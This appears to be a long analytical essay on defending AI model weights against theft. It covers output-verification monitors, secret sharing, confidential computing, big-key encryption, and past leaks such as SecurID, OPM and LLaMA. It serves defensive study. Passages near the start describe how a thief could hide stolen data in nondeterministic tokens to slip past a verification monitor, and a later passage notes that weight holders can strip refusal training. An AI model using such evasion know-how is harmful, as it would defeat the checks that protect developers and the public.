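The check cannot be perfect, because results differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can depend on how busy the computers are. Rinberg and colleagues found that these differences left more than one possible choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief could hide some data in those choices while producing only answers that the model could have given. The system can therefore expose a careless thief, but it only slows down one who hides data this way.

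Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 500 questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and allowed answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, they calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected, which would make the theft more than 200 times slower. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out a terabyte of answers a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. This estimate assumes the worst case for the company, and they expect a real thief to be less successful.

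The 200-day estimate is for a thief who cannot compress the weights. Compressing them by the illustrative factor of 16 would cut the time to 12.5 days, less than Mandiant's overall median dwell time. The two studies used different models and assumptions, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that a laboratory could not rely on the longer estimate.

The false alarm rate is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as less than 0.01 in one place and as 0.01%, a hundred times lower, in another. If the rate applies to each token, a 500-token answer would contain up to five false alarms on average at the higher rate, while only about one answer in twenty would contain any at the lower rate. Security staff would find it much harder to pick out a real theft at the higher rate.

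The method also works only if the thief does not control the logs or the verification server and does not know in advance which answers the server will check. Someone who assumes breach may doubt that these conditions hold, although a laboratory can isolate one verification server far more thoroughly than thousands of servers that answer customers. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights to repeat the calculations, and the laboratory must protect that copy too. Rinberg and colleagues also leave open whether a thief could find unusual questions whose answers vary more even without tampering, which would leave more room for hidden data.

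### What part of a model is worth to a thief

Stopping a transfer halfway achieves little if half a model is nearly as useful as a whole one. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less, but they did not test this. Rinberg and colleagues count a theft as successful only if the thief recovers every bit.

The assumption is plausible for an uncompressed file. A thief with only the first half of a model's layers can't finish the calculation that produces an answer. In this respect, weights are easier to protect than a customer database. A thief who takes 1% of a database can read everything about 1% of the customers, but probably couldn't get any answers from 1% of the weights. The thief could try to train replacements for the missing layers, which would take less training the more layers they had. Neither study measured how much this would cost.

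Compression makes the amount of data sent a poor measure of what the thief has gained. When Brown and colleagues reduced their smaller model to 0.58 bits per weight, the file was less than 4% of its original size. After repair, the model scored 48.4%, compared with 56.5% for the original. An alarm that goes off when 4% of a terabyte has been sent might come very early in the theft of an uncompressed model, or after the thief has a full compressed copy that is less accurate but still useful, and staff who see only the amount of traffic cannot tell which has happened.

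A partial copy may also save the thief work later. If staff cut the connection at 60% and the laboratory keeps using the same weights, a thief who gets back in needs only the remaining 40%.

One proposed defence is to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times do not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder. The laboratory could also switch to a newly trained model, which the old pieces would not help to complete, but it could not afford to do this after every alarm.

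### Ways out that avoid the network

A cap on network traffic has no effect on a thief who carries the weights out by hand. If an employee copies a terabyte to a portable drive and takes ten minutes to walk out of the building, the data leaves at an average of 13 gigabits per second, not counting the time to make the copy. That is 13,000 times the rate allowed by a cap of 1 megabit per second.

Both studies exclude this kind of theft. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker is not an insider who can use a portable drive. Rinberg and colleagues leave out stolen machines, uploads through a developer's laptop, and side channels (indirect signals such as a computer's timing or power use). A thief who removed a server's storage drive would have to get past any encryption, but no cap would slow them down.

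Anthropic's 2025 list of threats included break-ins to steal devices and the coercion of employees. An employee who wants access to its weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. These controls make it harder for one dishonest employee to copy the weights, but they do not stop two who work together. An administrator who can change the cap could also raise it, unless that change needs a second person's approval.

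A thief might also move the weights to a part of the company with looser limits. Mandiant describes attackers who copied virtual machines' disks directly from the underlying storage, without logging in to the machines or setting off their security software. An alarm on the server that runs the model would miss this kind of copying. A cap at the edge of the secure environment would still slow the transfer, but it would not apply if the thief could reach an unprotected backup or test copy.

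For these routes, the laboratory needs other ways to lengthen P or shorten D and R. For example, it could lock the drives into the servers or have guards search bags at the exit. The laboratory has to find a stolen drive before the thief leaves the building, so an inventory the next morning would be too late.

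## Whether secrecy can survive the compromise of part of a system

An intruder who takes over one machine gains little if nothing on that machine is useful by itself. Researchers have worked on storing secrets this way since the 1970s. With their methods, a secret can stay secret while an attacker holds part of it, which resembles the Withstand goal, and the owner can sometimes make the stolen part useless, which resembles Recover. Most of the methods are meant for files and keys, however, and a company needs all of a model's weights to answer customers.

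### Scattering a file in fragments

In 1985, Joni Fraga and David Powell presented a file system meant to tolerate both faults and intrusions. It led to a technique called fragmentation-redundancy-scattering, which Deswarte explains in *Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering* (1991). The system cuts a sensitive file into fragments, none of which contains significant information on its own. It makes several copies of each fragment, so that the file survives if somebody destroys a few. It then scatters the copies across sites in different places, so that an intruder at one site finds only unrelated fragments.

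Deswarte was reacting against centralized security systems, in which a single break-in or bribed administrator could give access to everything. In his design, each site has its own administrator, and an employee registers separately at every site with a different password. When she logs in, the sites vote on whether to admit her. An administrator who copies the passwords at one site still cannot impersonate her at the others.

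In *Intrusion Tolerance in Distributed Computing Systems*, Deswarte, Blain and Fabre call a system intrusion-tolerant if an intrusion into part of it does not endanger confidentiality, integrity or availability. This resembles NIST's Withstand goal, but their definition explicitly includes secrecy. NIST's framework lists fragmentation as an approach under Dynamic Positioning.

The team built a working prototype of the file server for a European research project. A weakness of the method is that somebody has to judge what counts as "significant information". One fragment of a patient's record might show a name and another a diagnosis, and a thief could learn something from either one alone.

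### Secret sharing

A mathematical method avoids that judgement. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) sought a way to store an encryption key without risking its loss or keeping many copies that thieves could find. He proposed dividing the secret into n pieces, or shares, so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. If k is two, the owner picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder a different point on it. Any two holders can work out the line and see where it crosses the axis. For a larger k, the owner uses a curve that takes k points to determine.

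Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that number. Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 7 and the line is 7 + 3x. The owner gives the servers numbered 1, 2 and 3 the values of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (from 13) and 5 (from 16). Servers 1 and 2 can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second:

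2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves 7

A thief with only the first share, 10, learns nothing about the secret. The secret could be any number from 0 to 10, because each possible secret has exactly one line that passes through that share, and the owner was equally likely to have picked any of those lines.

Secret sharing offers a much better trade-off between theft and loss than complete copies. In the earlier example of five independent sites, each with a 1% yearly risk, complete copies gave a thief a 4.9% chance of stealing the secret. If the owner instead stores five shares, any three of which can rebuild the secret, the thief has to succeed at three sites, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing the secret through accidents rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 100,000, which most owners would probably accept.

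### Renewing the shares

An attacker with enough time could still collect the shares one by one. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) studied an attacker who moves through a network like a virus. The attacker may eventually infect every machine, but never controls more than a fixed fraction of them at once. This is a fair description of an APT that spreads slowly while defenders clean the machines it has already infected.

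Shamir suggested a remedy in 1979. The owner can choose a new line that starts at the same secret and hand out new shares, which a thief cannot combine with old ones. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) builds on this idea with a procedure that lets the servers renew the shares themselves at regular intervals, without anyone reconstructing the secret.

In the example, the servers renew their shares by adding the line 4x. This line is zero at x = 0, so the secret doesn't change.

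| Server | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 (from 12) | 6 |

Servers 1 and 2 can still recover the secret, since 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. But suppose a thief copied the first server's share before the renewal and the second server's share after it. Both stolen shares are 10, so the thief computes 2 × 10 − 10 = 10, which is wrong. The two shares leave every number from 0 to 10 possible.

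The servers choose the 4 jointly. Each picks a random line through zero and sends every other server that server's value on the line, encrypted. If the three lines are x, 5x and 9x, they add up to 15x, which is 4x modulo 11. Each server adds the values it received to its old share, then erases the old share and everything else it used in the calculation.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to be kept for five years. If the servers holding shares of the secret renew them every week, a thief has one week to break into enough servers instead of five years. Suppose the thief has a 1% chance each week of breaking into any given server, independently of the others, and needs two servers out of three. Without renewal, the chance of getting the secret within five years is about 98%. If the servers renew their shares every week and remove any intruder at the same time, the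 chance is about 7.5%.

Renewing the shares allows a kind of recovery that the case against the resiliency goals seemed to rule out. After one share is stolen, one more break-in would expose the secret. Renewal restores the original margin of safety, even if the owner never noticed the theft, provided the thief is no longer in the system.

However, a thief who gets two shares from the same week can compute the 7, and renewing the shares afterward does not make it secret again. Herzberg and colleagues point out that an owner cannot always change the secret itself, giving medical records, wills and the formula for Coca-Cola as examples. Model weights are similar, since replacing them means training another model.

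The conditions for renewal are also demanding when the attacker is an APT:

- Fewer than half the servers may be under the attacker's control in any one period, and a server that the attacker controls during a renewal counts for the periods on both sides of it.
- The servers must really erase their old shares. A forgotten backup of last week's shares would give a thief a second chance.
- Each server must renew its private decryption key as well. A thief who has copied that key can read the renewal messages and update the stolen share.
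- Somebody must be able to remove the intruder. Herzberg and colleagues assume that restarting a server does this once staff or the other servers have detected a problem.

The last condition is the hardest to meet if nobody has noticed the intruder. An intruder who stays on one server gets its new share every week and needs to break into only one more server, in any week, to recover the secret. Restarting servers from clean copies before each renewal, whether or not anything looks wrong, would help against ordinary malware but not against a firmware implant. A flaw common to all the servers could also let a thief into two of them in the same week.

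### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Messaging apps instead keep changing the keys. Two people's phones typically have long-term keys that prove who the people are, and the phones use these to set up temporary keys that encrypt the messages. If the phones delete each temporary key after use, somebody who steals the long-term keys next year cannot decrypt this year's messages, even with a recording of all the encrypted traffic. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

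Protecting future messages after a theft is harder, because a thief with somebody's long-term key can pretend to be that person. Many cryptographers believed that no protocol could offer a guarantee in this situation. Garratt (2018), in *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security*, shows that a guarantee is possible under certain conditions. He, Katriel Cohn-Gordon and Cas Cremers had introduced the idea in 2016 and named it post-compromise security.

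Suppose a thief copies everything on Alice's phone, including her keys. Alice's and Bob's phones can then create a new secret value that the thief doesn't know, but only if they exchange messages at least once without the thief interfering. The next key depends on this value as well as on the long-term key, so the thief can no longer impersonate Alice with the stolen key alone. The phones must store some information between conversations for this to work. Garratt describes the process as a protocol healing itself.

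Forward secrecy and post-compromise security make the attacker do more work. In *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, Garratt compares them with older protocols, where an attacker can record the traffic, steal the keys later and read everything. With forward secrecy, the attacker must have the keys first and then intercept the conversation as it happens. If the protocol also has post-compromise security, the attacker must start interfering immediately after stealing the keys and continue without a break.

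Signal, the protocol that encrypts WhatsApp messages, changes its keys in this way. Garratt and his co-authors proved that its design has the property under certain assumptions, but they did not examine the software itself or people who use several devices. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, describes a standard for group conversations that is intended to provide both forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

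*How fast do you heal?*, by Blazy, Boureanu and colleagues, describes post-compromise security as limiting a breach to a certain number of messages. What the attacker has read can't be made secret again, but the method works well for conversations because people keep writing new messages for it to protect. A laboratory's weights are more like a single very long message, and new keys don't restore its secrecy once a thief has decrypted it.

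Garratt also distinguishes stealing a key from being able to use it for a while. Many organisations keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs documents on request but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the device for a day can sign anything that day, but nothing new after losing access. The intruder might still prepare signatures in advance and use them later, so Garratt adds a fresh random challenge to each conversation, which an old signature cannot satisfy.

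If an intruder can only send questions to a model, the laboratory can cut off access by closing the account, although the intruder keeps the answers already received. Closing the account does not stop an intruder who has copied the weights, because they can keep using the copy indefinitely. The laboratory can therefore recover from unauthorised use of a model as long as the intruder never gains the access needed to read the weights.

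### Splitting a model across machines

Secret sharing could protect stored weights without much difficulty. Each share is as large as the secret, so a one-terabyte model split into three shares would occupy three terabytes, and that much storage is cheap for an AI laboratory. More simply, the laboratory could encrypt the file and share only the 32-byte key.

Splitting the weights into shares protects them less well when the laboratory runs the model. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, three executives insert cards with their shares into a machine, which rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The complete key exists for perhaps a second. A server that answers customers all day would keep the complete weights in its memory throughout, and an intruder who reached it would not need the shares.

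Spreading a large model over several machines is a kind of fragmentation, though laboratories do it for capacity rather than secrecy. If ten machines each hold a tenth of the layers, an intruder who controls one gets only that tenth. However, the machines usually run the same software and have the same administrators, so a method of breaking into one will probably work on all ten.

Pieces of a model also lack the protection that renewal gives to shares. Each piece is the same today as it was last month, so a thief can collect the pieces over any length of time. If the laboratory runs fifty such groups, the thief can take each piece from whichever group is easiest to enter. Deswarte's separate administrators would help, since the laboratory could give each machine in a group to a different team with different credentials. But the machines exchange data constantly and have to sit close together,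 which limits how separate they can be.

### Computing without putting the secret together

In principle, machines can use shares without combining them. Herzberg and colleagues mention servers that use their shares to sign documents together without the signing key ever existing in one place. Multiparty computation extends this to any calculation, including a language model's.

Suppose one of the model's weights is 7, and two servers hold it as 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The servers can multiply the weight by 5, working modulo 11, without either one having the 7. The first computes 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11, and the second computes 4 × 5 = 20, which is 9. Their results add up to 13, which is 2 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 5 = 35.

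The servers can do this step without communicating, but most of a language model's work is harder. The result of one layer must also stay hidden because it was computed from hidden weights, so the next layer has to multiply hidden numbers together, which the servers can do only by exchanging messages. They also need to exchange messages to compare hidden numbers or pick the largest, and a language model performs these operations an enormous number of times for every token.

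*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) gives the newest estimate of the overhead. For a model with 70 billion weights, every private method it considers is 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary use. A token that normally takes 30 milliseconds would take 30 seconds to 50 minutes. The servers would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes for each token, which alone would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second connection. These figures are projections from published tests, most of them on smaller models.

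Measured speeds are not much better. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects earlier results, including about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours. The methods are improving, and *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a system about a quarter faster than the previous best of its type. But that speedup was measured on BERT-large, a language model with about one three-thousandth as many weights as the one-trillion-weight example.

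The traffic between the servers also makes weights harder to protect. Separating the servers protects the secret, so a laboratory would want them in different buildings under different staff. To produce a 500-token answer at 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, the servers would have to exchange 9 to 29 terabytes, many times the size of the whole model. The laboratory could not set a low egress cap on these connections, and a thief who had got into one server could hide a stolen share in the traffic.

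Many systems for private computation were also designed for a different purpose, to hide a customer's question from the company that runs the model. In some of them, the company's server still holds the complete weights, so an intruder there would get the whole model even if the questions were well hidden. To prevent this, a laboratory would have to choose a design that splits the weights between servers. At present costs, it might use such a design for a few especially sensitive calculations, but it couldn't run a commercial chatbot this way.

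### Confidential computing

In confidential computing, a processor keeps the secret in a protected area, often called an enclave, that the rest of the computer cannot read. This adds far less overhead than splitting the secret among several machines, because the secret stays whole. The SL5 draft's plan to decrypt weights only inside the accelerator is one version.

According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, earlier benchmarks put the slowdown below 7%. In *SpliTEE* (2026), an enclave on the computer's main processor slowed two small language models by roughly 8%. The models ran about 14 times slower in the enclave than on an unprotected graphics processor, mostly because the main processor was already about 13 times slower without any protection.

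Confidential computing keeps the weights secret even if everything outside the enclave is compromised, including a dishonest administrator's account. This helps because intruders usually start with ordinary software and stolen passwords. But it offers nothing like Shamir's guarantee, because breaking a single enclave reveals the complete weights or a complete piece of them. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of widely used confidential-computing processors, so a laboratory that relies on enclaves still needs guards and locked rooms.

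### Small keys and big keys

Encrypting the weights has the disadvantage of replacing a large secret with a small one. A 256-bit key would pass through an egress cap of 1 megabit per second in about a quarter of a millisecond. This does little harm as long as the encrypted file stays behind the same cap, because the thief still has to move a terabyte. But people encrypt files so that they can keep them in less secure places, such as a backup vault or a courier's van, and a thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the key.

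*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) suggests making the key enormous as well. Adi Shamir made a similar proposal at a conference in 2013. He assumed that undetectable intruders were already inside, and wanted to store small secrets, such as the Coca-Cola formula, as terabyte files that would be hard to smuggle out.

The key in this scheme might be a terabyte of random bits. Reading all of it for every message would be far too slow, so the computer uses only a tiny sample:

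1. It picks a fresh random number.
2. From this number, it calculates several hundred positions in the big key and reads the bit at each one.
3. It scrambles those bits, together with the random number, into an ordinary short key.
4. It encrypts the message with the short key and attaches the random number, so that anybody who has the big key can repeat the steps.

A thief who has copied part of the big key cannot know in advance which positions will be sampled. Suppose the thief has simply copied out the first tenth of the key, which would take about nine days at 1 megabit per second. For each sampled bit, the thief either knows the value or has to guess, so the chance of getting it right is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. For a sample of 500 bits, the chance of getting them all right is 0.55⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2⁴³¹.

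Bellare and colleagues found that a thief can do better by sending out a compressed summary of the whole key, which slightly improves the odds at every position, and they proved how much this helps. With 500 positions, the thief's chance rises to about 1 in 2²⁷⁴, which is still negligible. If half the key has leaked, the chance is about 1 in 2⁸⁴, and the owner would have to read roughly 1,500 bits per message instead of 468 to keep it below 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

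Here secrecy survives the theft of a large part of the secret, and the main drawback is the storage required. A random key also has an advantage over the weights because it cannot be compressed, whereas a thief may be able to compress the weights many times over.

The proof assumes, though, that the thief takes data from the big key before seeing any encrypted message. A thief who already has the encrypted weights knows the random number attached to them. If that thief later gets into a machine that holds the big key, they can compute the short key there and once again need to send out only 32 bytes.

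A laboratory could make this harder by encrypting the weights in many small blocks, each with its own random number. A one-terabyte model split into one-kilobyte blocks would have a billion short keys, totaling 32 gigabytes, which would take three days to send at 1 megabit per second. But the laboratory would have to read about 470 billion scattered bits of the big key to decrypt the model once. *Defending Against Key Exfiltration* (Bellare and Dai, 2017) reduced the number of reads that such schemes need, which would speed up decryption.

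Every machine that decrypts the weights would also need access to the big key. *Adaptively-Secure Big-Key Identity-Based Encryption* (Champion, Waters and Wu, 2025) mentions the inconvenience of storing a large key on all of a user's devices. A laboratory with dozens of server groups would have the same problem, with a second terabyte to guard at each location. A thief who reached the memory of a running server could take the decrypted weights without either key.

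## Whether a stolen copy loses its value

Once a thief has a usable copy of a secret, the disclosure is permanent, but the harm that follows can still vary. Someone can therefore accept that no recovery plan undoes the theft of a model's weights and still think resiliency engineers have work to do in reducing what the thief gains and what other people lose. How much the owner can reduce either one depends on whether the secret is a password, a fingerprint or a file of weights.

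### Three secrets that got out

A secret is revocable if its owner can make a stolen copy useless by replacing the secret. "One of the features of a good credential is it is revocable," the security consultant Jeff Schmidt told AIwire (2015), citing a cancelled credit card and a changed lock as examples. A stolen card number is valuable only until the bank stops accepting it.

In March 2011, the American security company RSA disclosed that an intruder had taken information about its login product, SecurID. A SecurID user carries a small device, or token, which displays a six-digit number that changes about once a minute. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, summarises a later magazine account, according to which a Chinese state actor stole the tokens' seeds. A seed is the secret number from which a token calculates its codes:

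code = f(seed, time)

The login server has the same seed, so it can calculate the same code and compare the two. A thief with the seed can also calculate the code, but usually needs the user's password too and has to know whose token it is. If the company gives the user a new token with a new seed, the server stops accepting codes from the old one. The thief still has the old seed but can't log in with it.

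RSA could therefore revoke what it had lost, but it was slow to do so for most customers. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Coviello (2011), then RSA's chairman, said the company had discovered the attack in progress, published protective steps and contacted thousands of customers. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011) nevertheless called RSA's lack of openness dangerous, because many companies and government agencies relied on the tokens.

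In late May, about ten weeks after the disclosure, somebody attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* reports that Lockheed confirmed the tokens had played a part and said it had acted early to replace all its tokens.

RSA then offered replacement tokens more widely, but insisted in an open letter quoted by IEEE Spectrum that the attack did not reflect a new weakness in SecurID. Dark Reading reported that RSA offered the new tokens to one third of customers, those who used SecurID to protect intellectual property and corporate networks. The others, who mostly used it for consumers' financial transactions, got extra monitoring. RSA had concluded that the thieves wanted defence secrets, not consumers' money.

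RSA's parent company, EMC, recorded a charge of $66.3 million for the expanded programme. By October 2011, Coviello knew of only one later attack in which the stolen information had been a factor, and the target had reported that the attack failed. He had an interest in presenting a good result, and other victims may not have known or spoken up. The attack on Lockheed came before RSA's wider offer, so the offer cannot explain why the attack failed. The new tokens did, however, prevent later attacks that relied on the old seeds.

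The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, could do far less to reduce the value of its stolen data. It disclosed two breaches in 2015, which investigators overwhelmingly linked to China. Together, the breaches exposed the records of about 22.1 million people, including applicants for security clearances and their families. In *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*, Schumach (2015) announced that the thieves had taken the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, five times the earlier estimate.

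Nobody can issue these people new fingerprints. Their employers could stop accepting fingerprints for logging in, which would end one use of the stolen data. But fingerprints also identify people, so a foreign border service that takes visitors' fingerprints could compare them with the stolen set and recognise an American official travelling under another name. The US government cannot prevent that.

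OPM instead tried to limit the consequences. A working group that included the FBI and the intelligence agencies was to study how adversaries might misuse the fingerprints and how to prevent it. Schumach said experts thought the ways to misuse them were limited at the time but could grow as technology changed. OPM also gave victims free credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, at first for three years, which Congress later extended to ten.

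Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) reports that the two contracts were together worth up to $756 million. A legal settlement in 2022 made another $63 million available to people who could show financial hardship, but the government paid out only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people. OPM decided against extending the protection beyond ten years because it cost a lot and drew very few claims.

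The low number of claims could mean that the theft did little harm. It could also mean that the thieves wanted intelligence. Credit monitoring can alert people to fraudulent loans in their names, but it would not reveal that a foreign agency was reading their security-clearance files.

Some of the stolen records may even gain value. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *Lawmakers propose giving 2015 OPM breach victims identity protection for life* that someone who was a junior employee in 2015 may now hold a more sensitive national security job. Foreign agencies can also combine the old records with data from newer thefts. The lawmakers proposed lifetime protection for the victims, although similar bills had failed before.

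Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, is a well-documented case of a company losing control of a model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the entire package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop found the model easily available through several such links.

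Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models. Vice reported that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests. In a takedown notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) told GitHub that the site was hosting the material or helping people download it. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders.

The requests probably made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites and may have discouraged law-abiding companies from using it, but they did not get the weights back. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from two US senators, says that the full model was online within days and open to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". The senators' letter, which Senator Hawley's office (2023) published in June, still referred to the model's "unrestrained availability".

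| | SecurID seeds (2011) | OPM fingerprints (2015) | LLaMA weights (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner make the copy useless? | Yes, by replacing the tokens | Only for logging in | No |
| What the owner did | Warned customers, replaced some tokens and added monitoring | Paid for identity protection and studied possible misuse | Sent takedown requests |
| Known result | One later attack, reportedly unsuccessful | Few claims, but intelligence use is hard to detect | Hosts removed some copies, and others kept circulating |
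| Value of the copy over time | Ends when the token is replaced | May rise or fall | Falls as better models appear |

Revoking the seeds works because a thief can use them only on a login server, which the defenders control. A thief can run stolen weights on their own computer, so the owner has nothing to reconfigure. Cryptographers' methods for renewing keys and shares help only before the thief has enough of a secret to use it.

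The LLaMA leak is an imperfect guide to the theft of a closely guarded model, though. Meta had already sent copies to outsiders, and whoever leaked the model made it public. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself. The number of such thefts since then, including in 2025 and 2026, is hard to know because a company may not notice that its weights were copied, and may not announce it if it does.

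### How long a stolen lead lasts

A model's commercial value depends partly on what people can get elsewhere. If a free model does the same work, few people will pay for the older one, and a stolen copy gives the thief little that others can't get. The time that open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how fast a stolen copy loses its competitive value.

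Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best models of any kind on average. It compared models using an index that combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

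"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. Epoch AI cautions that even six months may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

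The simplest example is a model stolen on the day of its release. If open models need four months to match it and the thief needs one month to put the copy into service, the thief has three months of advantage. In general:

months of advantage = L − a − d

L is the delay before open models catch up, a is the model's age in months when the thief finishes copying it, and d is the time the thief needs to get the copy working. If the thief finishes copying before the model's release, a is negative.

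| Case | L | a | d | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen on release day | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 months |
| The same, by Epoch AI's stricter standard | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 months |
| Stolen two months before release | 4 | −2 | 1 | 5 months |
| Copying starts on release day and takes 93 days | 4 | 3 | 1 | None |

In the last case, most of the lead is gone by the end of a 93-day transfer, so a cap on outgoing data can reduce the value of a theft even if nobody ever notices the thief. The cap helps less if the thief compresses the file, since a 13-day transfer would leave about two and a half months of the lead.

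A laboratory has more to lose from theft if it uses its best model internally for a long time before releasing it. The public delay does not start until the release, so someone who steals the model early also benefits from the secret period.

These figures are averages, and they compare the stolen copy only with models that anybody can download. A country whose own companies already have something nearly as good gains less from the theft. But a thief may also study the copy or use it to help train their own model, and that benefit lasts beyond the three months. LLaMA illustrates the decline in rank. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, according to Epoch AI's list of models. That was about four and a half months after LLaMA leaked.

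The delay also differs between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open and closed models on hacking in July 2026. In the first test, the models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

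AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that it estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it had fewer networks to test. The delay had been six to ten months in its tests of models from most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

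AISI did not expect the comparison to predict how soon open models would match the much larger jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Other tests support this caution. CAISI, its US government counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

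Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for the delay in hacking ability. With a seven-month delay, the formula implies that a thief who stole a model on its release day would have a six-month advantage in hacking, twice as long as in the general example.

### Why the danger can outlast the advantage

A stolen model works as well ten years later as it did when it was stolen, though its rank among other models falls. The lower rank matters to a company competing for customers, but an attacker can still use the model against a hospital if the hospital's software has a flaw that the model can find.

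A stolen copy that had lost all its competitive advantage could still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, the open model it placed six to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

A thief also escapes the owner's monitoring and filters, and AISI says that people who hold the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In its tests, refusals barely hindered the work, and The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. The developers had released those models' weights openly, so the results don't show how well the refusals of a carefully protected closed model would last, but they suggest that an owner should not rely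 on refusals.

AISI calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible". It is referring to deliberate releases, but an owner loses control in the same way after a theft, although fewer people have the weights at first.

The delay before open models catch up also gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of flaw that no earlier model could, and a hospital needs five months to replace the affected software. If open models reach that level after six months, the hospital finishes with a month to spare. But if a thief steals the model on release day and has it working a month later, the hospital is exposed to that thief for four months.

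By this reasoning, a theft does most of its additional harm early, because once an open model has the same ability, anybody can use that instead and the stolen copy adds less to the total danger. This is the best argument that even the risk of misuse fades, but it depends on somebody publishing an equally capable model. If developers or governments decided that some ability was too dangerous to release, the stolen copy could remain one of the few models with that ability outside a well-guarded laboratory, and the theft would matter for much longer.

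### What an owner can do about a stolen copy

Several measures can still reduce the harm, but the most technical ones have to be in place before the theft.

| Measure | Must it be ready before the theft? | Must the owner know of the theft? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted files | Yes | No, they may reveal it | The thief has to use or show the planted material |
| A fingerprint in the model | Yes | No, it may reveal it | The owner has to be able to question the stolen copy |
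| Weights locked to hardware | Yes | No | A thief may get the weights after decryption |
| Legal action | No | Yes | A court has to be able to reach the person responsible |
| Denying computing power | Mostly | Only to act against a particular thief | Small-scale use needs little hardware |
| Replacing the model | The replacement takes months to train | Only to speed up the change | The old copy keeps working |
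| Hardening likely targets | Works best if it starts early | Only for specific warnings | Many organisations have to act |

Tainted files and fingerprints help show that a theft took place. A tainted file stored beside the weights could, for example, mention an invented project, whose name would look suspicious if it appeared in another company's plans. A fingerprint is a mark in the model itself, such as an odd answer to a secret question.

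The strength of such evidence comes from using many questions. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 secret answers into its model, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any one of them. The thief trains the copy further and destroys half of them. The chance that an unrelated model would match ten or more is:

C(20, 10) × 0.001¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻²⁵

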